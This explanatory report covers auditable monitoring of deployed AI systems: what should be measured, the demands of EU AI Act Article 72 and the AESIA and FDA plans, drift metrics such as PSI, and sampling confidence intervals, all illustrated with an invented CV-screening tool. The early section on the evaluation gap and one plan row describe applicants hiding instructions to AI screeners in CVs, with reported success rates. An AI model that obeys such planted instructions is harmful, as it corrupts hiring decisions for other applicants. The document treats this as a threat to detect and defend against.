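# Auditable records of AI monitoring after release: methods, requirements and adoption

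## What monitoring after release is, and what makes its records auditable

Post-release monitoring is any measurement of an AI system's behaviour, use or effects once the system is in at least partial real use. For example, a bank might count how often its chatbot quotes a wrong interest rate, and a hospital might check how heavily doctors correct AI-drafted notes. Software teams monitored their products this way long before modern AI. More recently, companies have also been expected to keep records of the monitoring in a form that an auditor, regulator or customer can check.

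Providers and deployers, as the EU AI Act calls them, share the work of monitoring. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. For health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track the system's stability and drift, and the organisations that adopt it to watch whether clinical work stays safe. Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs.

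In an invented example, a vendor (the provider) sells a CV-screening tool built on a large language model to an employer (the deployer), which runs 20,000 applications a month through it. The tool gives each application a score from 0 to 100 and a recommendation, and human recruiters decide whom to invite. Their final say is only a partial safeguard. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) points out that a screening system can influence which applications get attention before any person looks at them.

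### Why tests before release are not enough

The vendor in the invented case will have tested its tool before selling it, using examples chosen in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the difference between results in such tests and behaviour in the real world the "evaluation gap". It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so the benchmarks did not reveal the increase in errors.

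One reason for the gap is that real inputs differ from test inputs, sometimes because people adapt to the AI system. Some applicants now hide instructions to AI screeners in their CVs. When Roy and colleagues planted such instructions, the attack worked about 96% of the time against the least protected set-up, and less than 6% of the time once the system marked CV text off from its own instructions. They used 210 CVs that a language model had generated for 14 jobs, so the experiment measures how vulnerable a tool can be. To learn how often real applicants hide instructions, an employer has to look at real applications.

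Outputs also vary between runs. Roy and colleagues put every CV through each of four models 20 times, because answers differed from call to call even at the setting that minimises randomness. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a range of models scored identical CVs repeatedly, and the spread of the scores ran from almost nothing to 29.5% of their average. At 29.5%, the scores of a CV that averages 60 points would typically swing by about 18 points either way. The order in which CVs are presented also affects the result. When the four models in *Can AI Judge You?* compared two CVs, all of them picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two picked it less than half the time if it came first.

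Conditions can also change after the sale. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists shifting data, users who adjust their behaviour to the system's outputs, and unplanned uses. The product may change too. Roy and colleagues calculated the score cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no recommendations. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that invites everyone scoring above 60 could therefore get a quite different shortlist after the vendor swaps the underlying model, even if the employer keeps the same rule.

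### What practitioners monitor, and what they lack

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. (An appendix gives the total as over 250 participants, but the sessions it lists add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team arrived at six categories of monitoring.

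| Category | What people measure | Example in the invented CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of applications without a recommendation that in fact meet every requirement |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Hours in which the tool returned no scores |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often recruiters overrule a recommendation |
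| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Number of CVs with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and internal rules | Share of applicants who received a required notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Whether one group fares worse across all employers that use the tool |

The categories offer a vocabulary, but most of the report lists what is missing, starting with trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Shared terms are also lacking. Even "AI incident" has no clear definition, and each public database of incidents applies its own criteria. Participants also complained about missing ground truth, the correct answer against which to judge an output. In the CV case, for example, the employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the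 job.

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems work together. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the hosts took notes instead of recording the discussions and invited participants to the two smaller workshops for their expertise. The report is good evidence of which problems practitioners experience, but it provides little evidence of how many companies monitor well.

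### Watching, documenting and verifying

One workshop participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" NIST lists the question as open. Much of the confusion goes away if we distinguish between watching, documenting and verifying. In the invented case, an analyst at the employer is watching when she looks at a sample of applications each month and notices a problem. She is documenting when she writes down what she looked at and what she found. Verifying happens when someone who had no part in the work uses her document and the underlying data to check whether what she wrote is true. A company can watch closely without writing anything down, or file monthly reports that no outsider could confirm.

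In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as an AI system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against pre-existing standards. They distinguish it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its outputs. A company can therefore make a system auditable even when nobody can explain the model inside it, as long as the documents, data and logs are available. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders tend to distrust a company's internal audits, partly because the company rarely shares the results.

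Monitoring draws on logs, which are records that a system writes automatically when a defined event occurs. The CV tool might write one entry each time it scores an application. For AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging and that deployers configure it, protect it and act on its alerts.

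Logs alone are seldom enough to settle a dispute. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version answered, with which settings, and who approved it. In many organisations those facts are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. An audit trail brings them together in a time-ordered record that links technical events to human decisions, so that a third party can reconstruct what happened. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail can establish that a change came before a complaint, but people must still judge whether the change caused it.

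Model cards and datasheets are an older kind of documentation with a different purpose. A model card, a format that researchers introduced in 2019, summarises a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations, and datasheets and data cards do something similar for datasets. *MetaGAI* (2026) notes that the parts of model cards on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for only 67% of the models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, with a median length of 238 words. Even an excellent card describes a system at one moment, and according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), major updates to a model rarely lead to matching updates of its documentation. Monitoring records, by contrast, gain a dated entry for every check, change of version and complaint, and keep the old entries. In the invented case,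 a card from January could tell a rejected applicant's lawyer what the vendor meant the tool to do, but not which version scored the application in October.

### Five tests of an auditable record

A monitoring record is auditable if someone set the criteria beforehand and the record is complete, cannot be altered unnoticed, names a responsible person, and has enough detail for another person to repeat the check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five similar conditions for a defensible audit of an AI agent, and argues that a record can fail any one of them while meeting the others.

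Auditable records need **criteria fixed beforehand**, because without them two careful examiners can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, because a given score meant the same risk in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues take the dispute as proof that an audit depends on its specification.

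*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example of a specification. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Nobody can check this, because it names no policy, period or records. The testable version is narrower. It covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, with each one measured against version 3 of a written policy. Fixed criteria may become less useful over time because of Goodhart's law, which participants in the NIST workshops brought up: a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. A company can therefore revise its criteria, as long as it dates the revision and does not apply it to past months.

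**Completeness** requires the record to cover every event in its scope, including the embarrassing ones. Omissions are hard to detect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unlogged action leaves no gap, even in a log whose entries are cryptographically linked to one another. Finding omissions therefore requires a second count from a separate source. For the agent's emails, Zhao and colleagues use the mail gateway through which every outgoing message must pass. The employer in the CV case could compare the tool's log with its own database of applications received.

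**Integrity** requires that later changes to the record be detectable. A shared spreadsheet fails this requirement because anyone with access can overwrite last month's figure without leaving a visible trace.

**An auditable record names a responsible person.** A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A department's name does not answer that question. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed records the owner, reason and scope of every approval, in the same sequence as the technical events.

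An auditable record needs enough detail for an auditor to repeat the check. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information the log omits, no number of other entries can settle whether anyone broke the rule. *Can AI Judge You?* illustrates this. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version in every run. A log of only the shortlist decisions would not show that the score had dropped.

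When the tool's outputs vary between runs, an examiner who runs an old CV through it again may get a different score even though the original record was accurate. The record therefore has to preserve the original outputs, so that the examiner can recompute the check's result from them.

### One check, two records

Suppose that each month in the invented case, two recruiters re-read 200 applications that the tool did not recommend. Without seeing the scores, they count how many meet every requirement in the job advertisement. A weak record of the October check might read, in full: "CV tool check done. Sample looked fine, a few borderline cases. No action needed. HR team."

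A strong record of the same check would hold the following, all of it invented.

| Test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Monitoring plan, version 3, in force since 12 January 2026: act if more than 5% of the sample meets every requirement |
| Completeness | Applicant database: 20,000 applications received, 1–31 October 2026. Tool's log: 19,988 scored. The other 12 were unreadable files; recruiters read them by hand (numbers attached) |
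| Integrity | Digital fingerprint of the finished record lodged with internal audit on 5 November |
| Responsible person | R. Haddad, head of recruitment, who informed the vendor on 4 November and ordered a second reading of the affected job profiles by 18 November |
| Detail | Tool version 4.2; 13,100 applications not recommended; random sample of 200, with application numbers, stored scores and the verdicts of reviewers J. Novak and P. Lindqvist; 14 of 200 (7%) met every requirement |

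The strong record makes the employer look worse. If the sample is representative, the tool passed over about 900 qualified people in one month. The strong record also gives outsiders the material to dispute the 5% limit or the reviewers' verdicts. With the weak record, nobody can tell whether "a few borderline cases" meant three people in the sample or the same 14.

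## The monitoring plan

A monitoring plan sets out in advance what people will measure, how often, who will do it, and what result triggers action. In the hypothetical October check, the employer had to act because 7% of the sample met every requirement, which was above the 5% limit set in the January plan.

### The entries, and what an auditor can do with them

A usable plan covers the system and version, the risks, the data sources, the measures, their frequency, the thresholds, the owners, the escalation route and the next review date.

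The system and version named in the plan determine which evidence counts. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that its provider retrains overnight for about a month, while the hospital's engineers alter it through a separate interface. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Twelve institutions hold licences for it. Ferrario argues that the EU AI Act covers changes to a system over time but has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The CV vendor would face this problem as soon as two customers chose different settings. If the plan records the version, settings and purpose, an auditor can check whether a result concerns the tool that scored a particular applicant.

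An auditor can compare the risks in the plan with those in the provider's risk assessment to find any that nobody monitors. The plan also lists data sources, so the auditor knows where to get the original figures to recompute a result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts such sources into data on where a model has been integrated, how people use the resulting applications, and what impacts and incidents have occurred. A vendor of CV-screening software that plans to collect only usage data will know how many job applications it scored but little about what happened to the applicants.

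The plan needs to give each measure's formula as well as its name, so that two people get the same number from the same data. It also needs to state how often each measure is checked, so that an auditor knows how many records to expect. If the plan calls for a monthly check and the file holds eleven reports for the year, one is missing.

A threshold is a value, set in advance, that requires someone to act when a result crosses it. An auditor can compare the date the threshold was set with the date of the result to see whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the result. The auditor can interview the named owner and ask whether that person had the authority to stop the tool. The escalation route specifies who must be told next and how soon, which the auditor can compare with dated messages. An overdue review suggests that nobody is maintaining the plan.

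All this shows whether a company followed its plan, but the plan itself may be bad. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, therefore ask providers to justify their choice of measures, frequency and human involvement. They developed their 488-question checklist with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Even one sentence of reasoning beside each threshold would help, because an auditor could then dispute the choice of 5%.

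### What Article 72 asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a monitoring plan. High-risk systems are those in the categories subject to the Act's strictest product duties, such as software that filters job applications. The Act calls this duty post-market monitoring, and it requires providers to collect and review experience from systems they have put on the market. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, gives the details.

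The provider must collect, document and analyse data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for customers to complain would not be enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and they must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity as well as accuracy. If the plan for the CV tool covered only the quality of the scores, for example, the provider would not learn whether recruiters ever overrule them.

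Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, the employer might feed the tool's scores into a second AI product that schedules interviews, and an error in the scores would then affect the schedule.

Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the system. It gives no figures, so providers must judge how much monitoring is enough, and auditors may disagree with them. Because the standard depends on the system's risk, a small vendor whose tool sorts 20,000 applications a month cannot use its own size to justify a sparse plan.

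The plan is part of the technical documentation, which a provider uses to show that its system meets the requirements, so the plan must exist before the first sale. Providers can choose their own layout for now because the Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance with a template.

Providers need not collect sensitive operational data from police forces and other law-enforcement deployers. Makers of certain products who already have a monitoring plan under other EU product laws may add the AI entries to that plan, if the protection stays equivalent. Financial institutions may do the same for some of their systems.

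### The Spanish guideline

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 72. The guide developed from the country's pilot sandbox, a scheme in which companies and authorities work through the Act's duties together. AESIA last revised it in December 2025, before the EU amended the article.

In the guide's technical set-up, the AI system writes records, a second component collects them, a database stores them, and an alert system compares them with expected ranges. Supervisors also need a screen where they can search the records themselves. AESIA recommends that the alert system also send periodic messages when everything is normal. This is useful for audits because a lack of alerts could otherwise mean either that the AI system is working normally or that the alert system is broken.

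AESIA distinguishes indicators from data. In its example, a blood-sugar reading of 115 mg/dL from a smart insulin pump is data. It becomes an indicator once the provider adds an acceptable range (70 to 99) and says what a reading outside that range means, in this case that someone must examine the patient's condition in depth.

In AESIA's scheme, the plan combines continuous automatic monitoring with periodic manual tests. It also covers incident reports, communication with users and authorities, training, adaptation to new circumstances and, if possible, an independent assessment. The provider should describe each monitoring task and state its objective, its frequency, the person responsible and how the result is recorded. Each indicator needs its data source, its normal range and, where applicable, the risk it relates to. The file also includes a blank incident form and a list of training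 sessions.

The annexes list 27 indicators in four groups. AESIA presents the security group as examples and the rest as a minimum to build on.

| Group | Number | Examples, with AESIA's illustrative ranges |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 8 | Share of wrong predictions (0–10%); recall, the share of actual positive cases that the system finds (80–100%); shifts in the statistics of the inputs |
| Infrastructure | 8 | Processor use (20–90%); memory use (30–95%) |
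| User actions | 6 | Logins (100–1,000 a day); predictions requested per user (0–1,000 a day) |
| Security | 5 | Failed logins (0–100 a day); unauthorised changes to files (a single one matters) |

Most of these indicators show whether the system is running. None compares outcomes between groups of people or counts how often users overrule the system. A hiring-tool vendor that copied the annexes into its plan would track server temperature but would not learn whether the tool recommends fewer women. However, AESIA also tells providers to choose indicators based on their own risk assessment, which is more useful for a hiring tool than the tables are.

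The ranges are not suitable for copying either, because they are inconsistent. In one example the insulin pump normally makes about 45 predictions a minute, while in another the expected range is 90 to 180.

An error in AESIA's guide shows why the plan should include the formula for a metric. To explain "96% accuracy", the guide suggests saying that of every 100 employees the system picked for promotion, 96 deserved it. That describes precision, whereas AESIA's annex defines accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. The two can differ widely. If a system picks 100 of 1,000 employees, 96 of them correctly, and overlooks 300 others who also deserved promotion, its precision is 96% but its accuracy is just under 70%.

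The guide deals better with missing ground truth, for example when nobody can tell whether the system was right not to promote someone. AESIA recommends a control sample, a group of employees whom the personnel department assesses in the old way, so that the company can compare its decisions with the system's. The sample also helps if the provider retrains the system. Retraining on promotions that the system recommended reinforces its early tendencies, and decisions that people made separately can correct this. Human assessors have biases of their own, however, so a control sample measures how far the system agrees with them but cannot prove that either is right.

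AESIA also wants providers to keep a history of test results, which can show a decline that a threshold alone would miss. For example, accuracy could fall from 99.8% to 99.6% and then to 99.2% without dropping below a floor of 98%.

### A one-page plan for the CV tool

The following plan is invented, as are the companies and people in it. The vendor has a longer plan for all its customers, and this page is the part it agreed on with the employer. This is version 3, which the October record cites.

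This plan covers all 4.x releases of the CV-screening tool, which ranks applications that recruiters then decide on. It is in force from 12 January 2026 and will next be reviewed on 11 January 2027, or before any change of the underlying language model. Owners report a crossed threshold within two working days to R. Haddad (employer) and T. Okafor (vendor), either of whom can suspend the tool.

| Risk | Data source | Measure and frequency | Threshold | Owner and first step |
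|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes over qualified people | Random sample of 200 applications not recommended | Share that meet every requirement, judged by two recruiters without the scores; monthly | Above 5% | R. Haddad, head of recruitment: second reading of affected job profiles within ten working days |
| Unequal treatment | Tool's log; voluntary survey of applicants | Lowest group's recommendation rate divided by the highest group's; quarterly | Below 0.80 | S. Moreau, employer's compliance officer: review by job profile |
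| Recruiters follow the tool blindly | Recruiters' decisions in the applicant database | Share of recommendations overruled; monthly | Below 2% or above 20% | R. Haddad: interviews with recruiters |
| Hidden instructions in CVs | Vendor's scan of incoming files | Number of such CVs that the tool recommended; weekly | 1 | L. Brandt, vendor's security lead: block and rescore |
| Scores shift without notice | 300 fixed reference CVs | Average change from the January scores; weekly and before each release | More than 3 points | T. Okafor, vendor's product lead: hold or reverse the release |
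| Harm that nobody listed | Complaints; recruiters' free-text notes | Number of reports on the same theme; monthly reading of all of them | 3, or 1 that alleges discrimination | S. Moreau: written inquiry, then a decision on a new row |
| Vendor loses sight of use | Employer's monthly data file | Days late; monthly | 10 | T. Okafor: reminder, then the fallback in the contract |

Each row of the plan produces a record that an outsider can ask to see, but this does not guarantee good monitoring. Two recruiters can misjudge 200 applications, and few applicants may answer the survey.

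### The American plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepts a related kind of plan called a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker of a device states in advance which changes it will make and how it will check them. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. Once FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again for each one.

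FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. The maker first describes the changes, preferably a small number of specific ones. It then sets out a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes individually and together. A table links each change to the methods that will test it.

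One of FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, within a fixed margin. If the new version passes, the maker can release it. If the new version can also predict instability, the maker needs a new application before advertising this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

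Under the plan, if a change fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of the law, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

A monitoring plan sets out how a company will detect problems, and a change plan sets out which changes it may then make to the product. The two plans overlap after an update. FDA asks makers how they will track adverse events for each version, detect worse performance in a subgroup of patients, respond to previously unknown risks, and return to an earlier version if necessary. These questions would also suit the CV vendor.

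The bigger difference is who approves the document. FDA reviews the change plan beforehand, and a maker generally needs a new application to alter it. Some EU providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance through what the Act calls internal control, as Ferrario notes. These providers can quickly improve or weaken a monitoring plan, so auditors need the old versions.

EU law has a parallel to the American plan. A substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the original check, and *Article 43* contains the corresponding rule. It is less clear how far advance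 planning protects the CV vendor when it swaps one language model for another, because the recital says a change of software architecture can trigger a new assessment. Punzi and colleagues advise providers to write down the criteria they will use to judge each foreseeable change.

Neither system has settled how to handle a language model that grades another AI's outputs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) observes that FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders. If the CV vendor replaced the two recruiters with an AI grader, its plan would need another row for checking the grader.

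### Who does what, and what happens when no data come back

The provider writes the plan that Article 72 requires and remains responsible for it. The deployer has a narrower duty. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, as quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), it must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. AESIA mentions suspension only for a deployer that cannot reach the provider, but Article 26(5) has no such condition, so the employer should not keep using the tool while it waits for the vendor to respond.

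In the invented case, the vendor can test releases, scan for hidden instructions and compare scores over time, but only the employer knows whom the recruiters invited, how often they overruled the tool and which applicants complained. Four of the seven rows in the plan depend at least partly on the employer's information.

A third company supplies the language model underlying the vendor's tool. According to Punzi and colleagues, the vendor is legally responsible for the finished tool, but the Act entitles it to only part of the documentation that the supplier must keep for the authorities. The vendor can ask for more by contract, including notice of model changes. The weekly test on reference CVs is meant to catch unannounced changes.

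Suppose the employer sends nothing. Under Article 72, data "may be provided by deployers", and under Article 26(5), deployers provide information "where relevant". Neither wording clearly requires the employer to deliver a monthly file. The vendor still has a duty to monitor the tool, because it can get data from other sources. It could pay independent recruiters to judge a set of test applications, or use results from other customers with the same version and settings. It would then know something about the tool in general, but nothing about how this employer's recruiters treat the scores.

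The practical remedy is a contract that specifies which file is due, when it is due and what happens if it does not arrive, up to ending the service. If a month's data is missing, the record should read "no data received" and give the dates of the reminders, because a blank or a zero would suggest that the month had no problems.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

A monitoring plan covers only the harms its writers could foresee. Worse, it can narrow attention, since staff who have a fixed list to fill in may stop looking for other harms.

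A monitoring plan can help catch some problems that nobody predicted by including open channels, such as complaints and free-text notes. It should also schedule reviews in which someone is responsible for turning what comes in into new measures. A change in circumstances can also make a review necessary. In one of AESIA's examples, a company merges with another whose employees are missing from the system's data, and the provider then has to reconsider its risks, indicators and chain of notification.

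Fixed measures can also help uncover problems they don't directly measure. In AESIA's invented promotion case, an alarm goes off because the ethnic make-up of the inputs has shifted. The team investigates and finds that historical data are lowering some employees' chances of promotion. The example doesn't prove that this works in practice, but it suggests that when a measure crosses its threshold, the team should look for the cause and not just bring the measure back within range.

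Complaints have a serious weakness in hiring, because rejected applicants cannot tell whether hundreds of similar people were also rejected. The recruiters who re-read the monthly sample should therefore also note anything odd, whether or not it affects the count. Even that fails if the harm is spread across employers. An applicant the tool marks down at ten companies appears in each company's records as a single unsuccessful candidate. Only the vendor can notice the pattern, and only if its own plan compares results across customers.

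## Measures, thresholds and sampling

Two analysts who apply the monitoring plan's formula to the same applications can still get different numbers if they disagree about which cases to count or how to handle problems such as an empty category. Most results come from samples, so the record should include an estimate of how much each result could vary by chance.

### Input drift

Inputs are cheap to monitor because they are available at once, whereas the correct outputs may take months to emerge. The most common measure of input drift, the population stability index (PSI), comes from banking, where analysts check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones in the data behind a credit model. The analyst sorts cases into bands, finds each band's share in a baseline period and its share now, and calculates:

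PSI = sum over all bands of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so every band that grows or shrinks adds to the total. Suppose the employer in the invented case sorts applications by the tool's score. Scores are outputs, but if the tool has not changed, a shift in them usually means that the applications have changed.

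| Score band | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 20% | 35% | +0.15 | +0.560 | 0.084 |
| 40–69 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| 70–100 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.130 |

By custom, analysts take no action when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model when it is higher. By this rule, the employer should investigate its PSI of 0.13. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to an example in Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Lewis did not link them to a particular size of shift or to how much samples vary. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that banks apply them without reference to how often they raise false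 alarms or miss real changes.

Interpreting a PSI value requires knowing the sample size. If nothing has changed and the baseline is fixed, PSI multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends on the number of bands. With three bands, chance alone pushes PSI above 0.12 in 5% of samples of 50 applications, and above 0.0003 in 5% of samples of 20,000. A PSI of 0.13 is barely distinguishable from chance if it comes from 50 applicants for one job, but it is clear evidence of a change if it comes from a month's intake of 20,000.

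Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several situations. With ten bands, 50 cases and no change at all, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the datasets. With 500 cases and a moderate real shift, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. The second result is unsurprising because the simulated shift had a true PSI of 0.1, and a large sample should give a value close to that. Whether a shift of 0.1 matters depends on how the model is used, which a universal cut-off does not take into account.

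*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested PSI on 30 simulated days during which nothing changed, using ten bands and an alarm limit of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it raised one on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. This is partly because, with ten bands and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the alarm limit.

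Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, as a default for small and moderate batches. In large batches, however, it can flag differences that hardly anyone would care about. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male. With samples of 100,000, the test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

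It therefore makes more sense to decide in advance how large a change is tolerable. Potgieter and colleagues suggest limits that managers can understand, such as a maximum shift of five percentage points in any band. In their review, du Pisanie and colleagues propose an even simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the CV example, the overlap is 20 + 45 + 20 = 85%, so the equivalent of 15% of applications has moved to another band.

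Recomputing a PSI also requires knowing how the first analyst treated empty bands and whether the baseline was itself a sample. A band that is empty in one period makes the PSI infinite, so some analysts leave it out. If the baseline is a sample, the multiplier for the chi-square test is nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. In simulations with five bands and samples of equal size, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) found that using m instead raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

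### Errors in a sample

A drift measure does not show whether the tool is making mistakes. Somebody has to check the outputs to find out. Suppose the CV tool also writes a one-sentence reason for each recommendation, and recruiters compare 400 randomly chosen reasons with the CVs. If 12 of the reasons misstate the CV, the sample's error rate is 3%.

Another 400 would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, as the method behind it captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. With p for the observed share, n for the sample size and z = 1.96, its limits are:

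[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 400 cases, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so the employer could not honestly claim that the error rate is below 5%.

The same calculation gives October's result of 14 cases in 200, or 7%, an interval of 4.2% to 11.4%. The number of overlooked people, estimated at 900, could therefore be anywhere from roughly 550 to 1,500, and the true rate may have been below the plan's 5% limit. The employer was still right to act, because the plan ties action to the sample result. A sample can also miss a rate that is above the limit. If the true rate were 7% every month, a sample of 200 would show 5% or less about one month in six.

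If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true error rate may still be above zero. The rule of three puts its upper limit at about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors. After 400 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%. A vendor that wants to claim fewer than one error in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean cases.

When errors are rare, a random sample must be large to include enough of them. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, by the Amazon researchers Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), tests a method that divides cases into groups, reviews more of those that the model's scores mark as doubtful, and then corrects for the uneven selection. For example, a case with four times the usual chance of selection counts for a quarter as much.

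The tests covered six datasets. On a company dataset of about 342,000 cases with an error rate of 0.44%, random sampling would have needed roughly 3,000 reviews to match the precision of 500 reviews chosen with this method, or about six times as many. On credit defaults, it would have needed only 1.4 times as many. At 2,500 reviews on the company dataset, the more doubtful cases alone were a slightly better guide than the combined method. An employer that samples this way has to record each case's chance of selection, because nobody can recompute the error rate without it.

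### When the truth comes late or never

Reviewers can check a stated reason against a CV on the same day. But a bank learns whether a borrower defaults only months later, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for outcomes the "blind period". Many companies use proxies during this period, such as shifts in the inputs or in the model's scores.

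Solozobov tested such proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing artificial drift and withholding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The combined proxies detected every case in which the inputs had changed, but none in which only the relation between the inputs and fraud had changed. No measure computed only from inputs can detect a change that leaves them the same. Fraudsters can cause such a change by copying the habits of honest customers. In hiring, a professional licence might lose its value after a change in the law while CVs look the same as before.

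A more ambitious approach is to look for signs of model failure without using true outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents an algorithm designed to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones using disagreement between models. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs. The algorithm may be useful as an early warning, but it cannot replace checking a modest number of cases with known outcomes.

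Researchers have paid little attention to monitoring AI systems with few or no labels (known correct answers). The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) includes 45 works that aim to detect declining performance, but only six that aim to monitor without labels and two that aim to monitor with few labels.

For the CV tool, the recruiters' monthly second reading is the practical substitute. Its result should be recorded as "disagreement with reviewers" rather than "errors".

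### Groups, overrides and complaints

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that 40 of the 400 reviewed applicants are over 55, and that three of the 12 errors concern them. Their error rate is 7.5%, against 2.5% for everyone else. But the intervals overlap, running from 2.6% to 20% for the older applicants and from 1.3% to 4.7% for the rest, so the tool could be several times worse for older applicants or no worse at all. The employer can find out by reviewing extra applications from small groups, again correcting for this when it calculates the overall rate.

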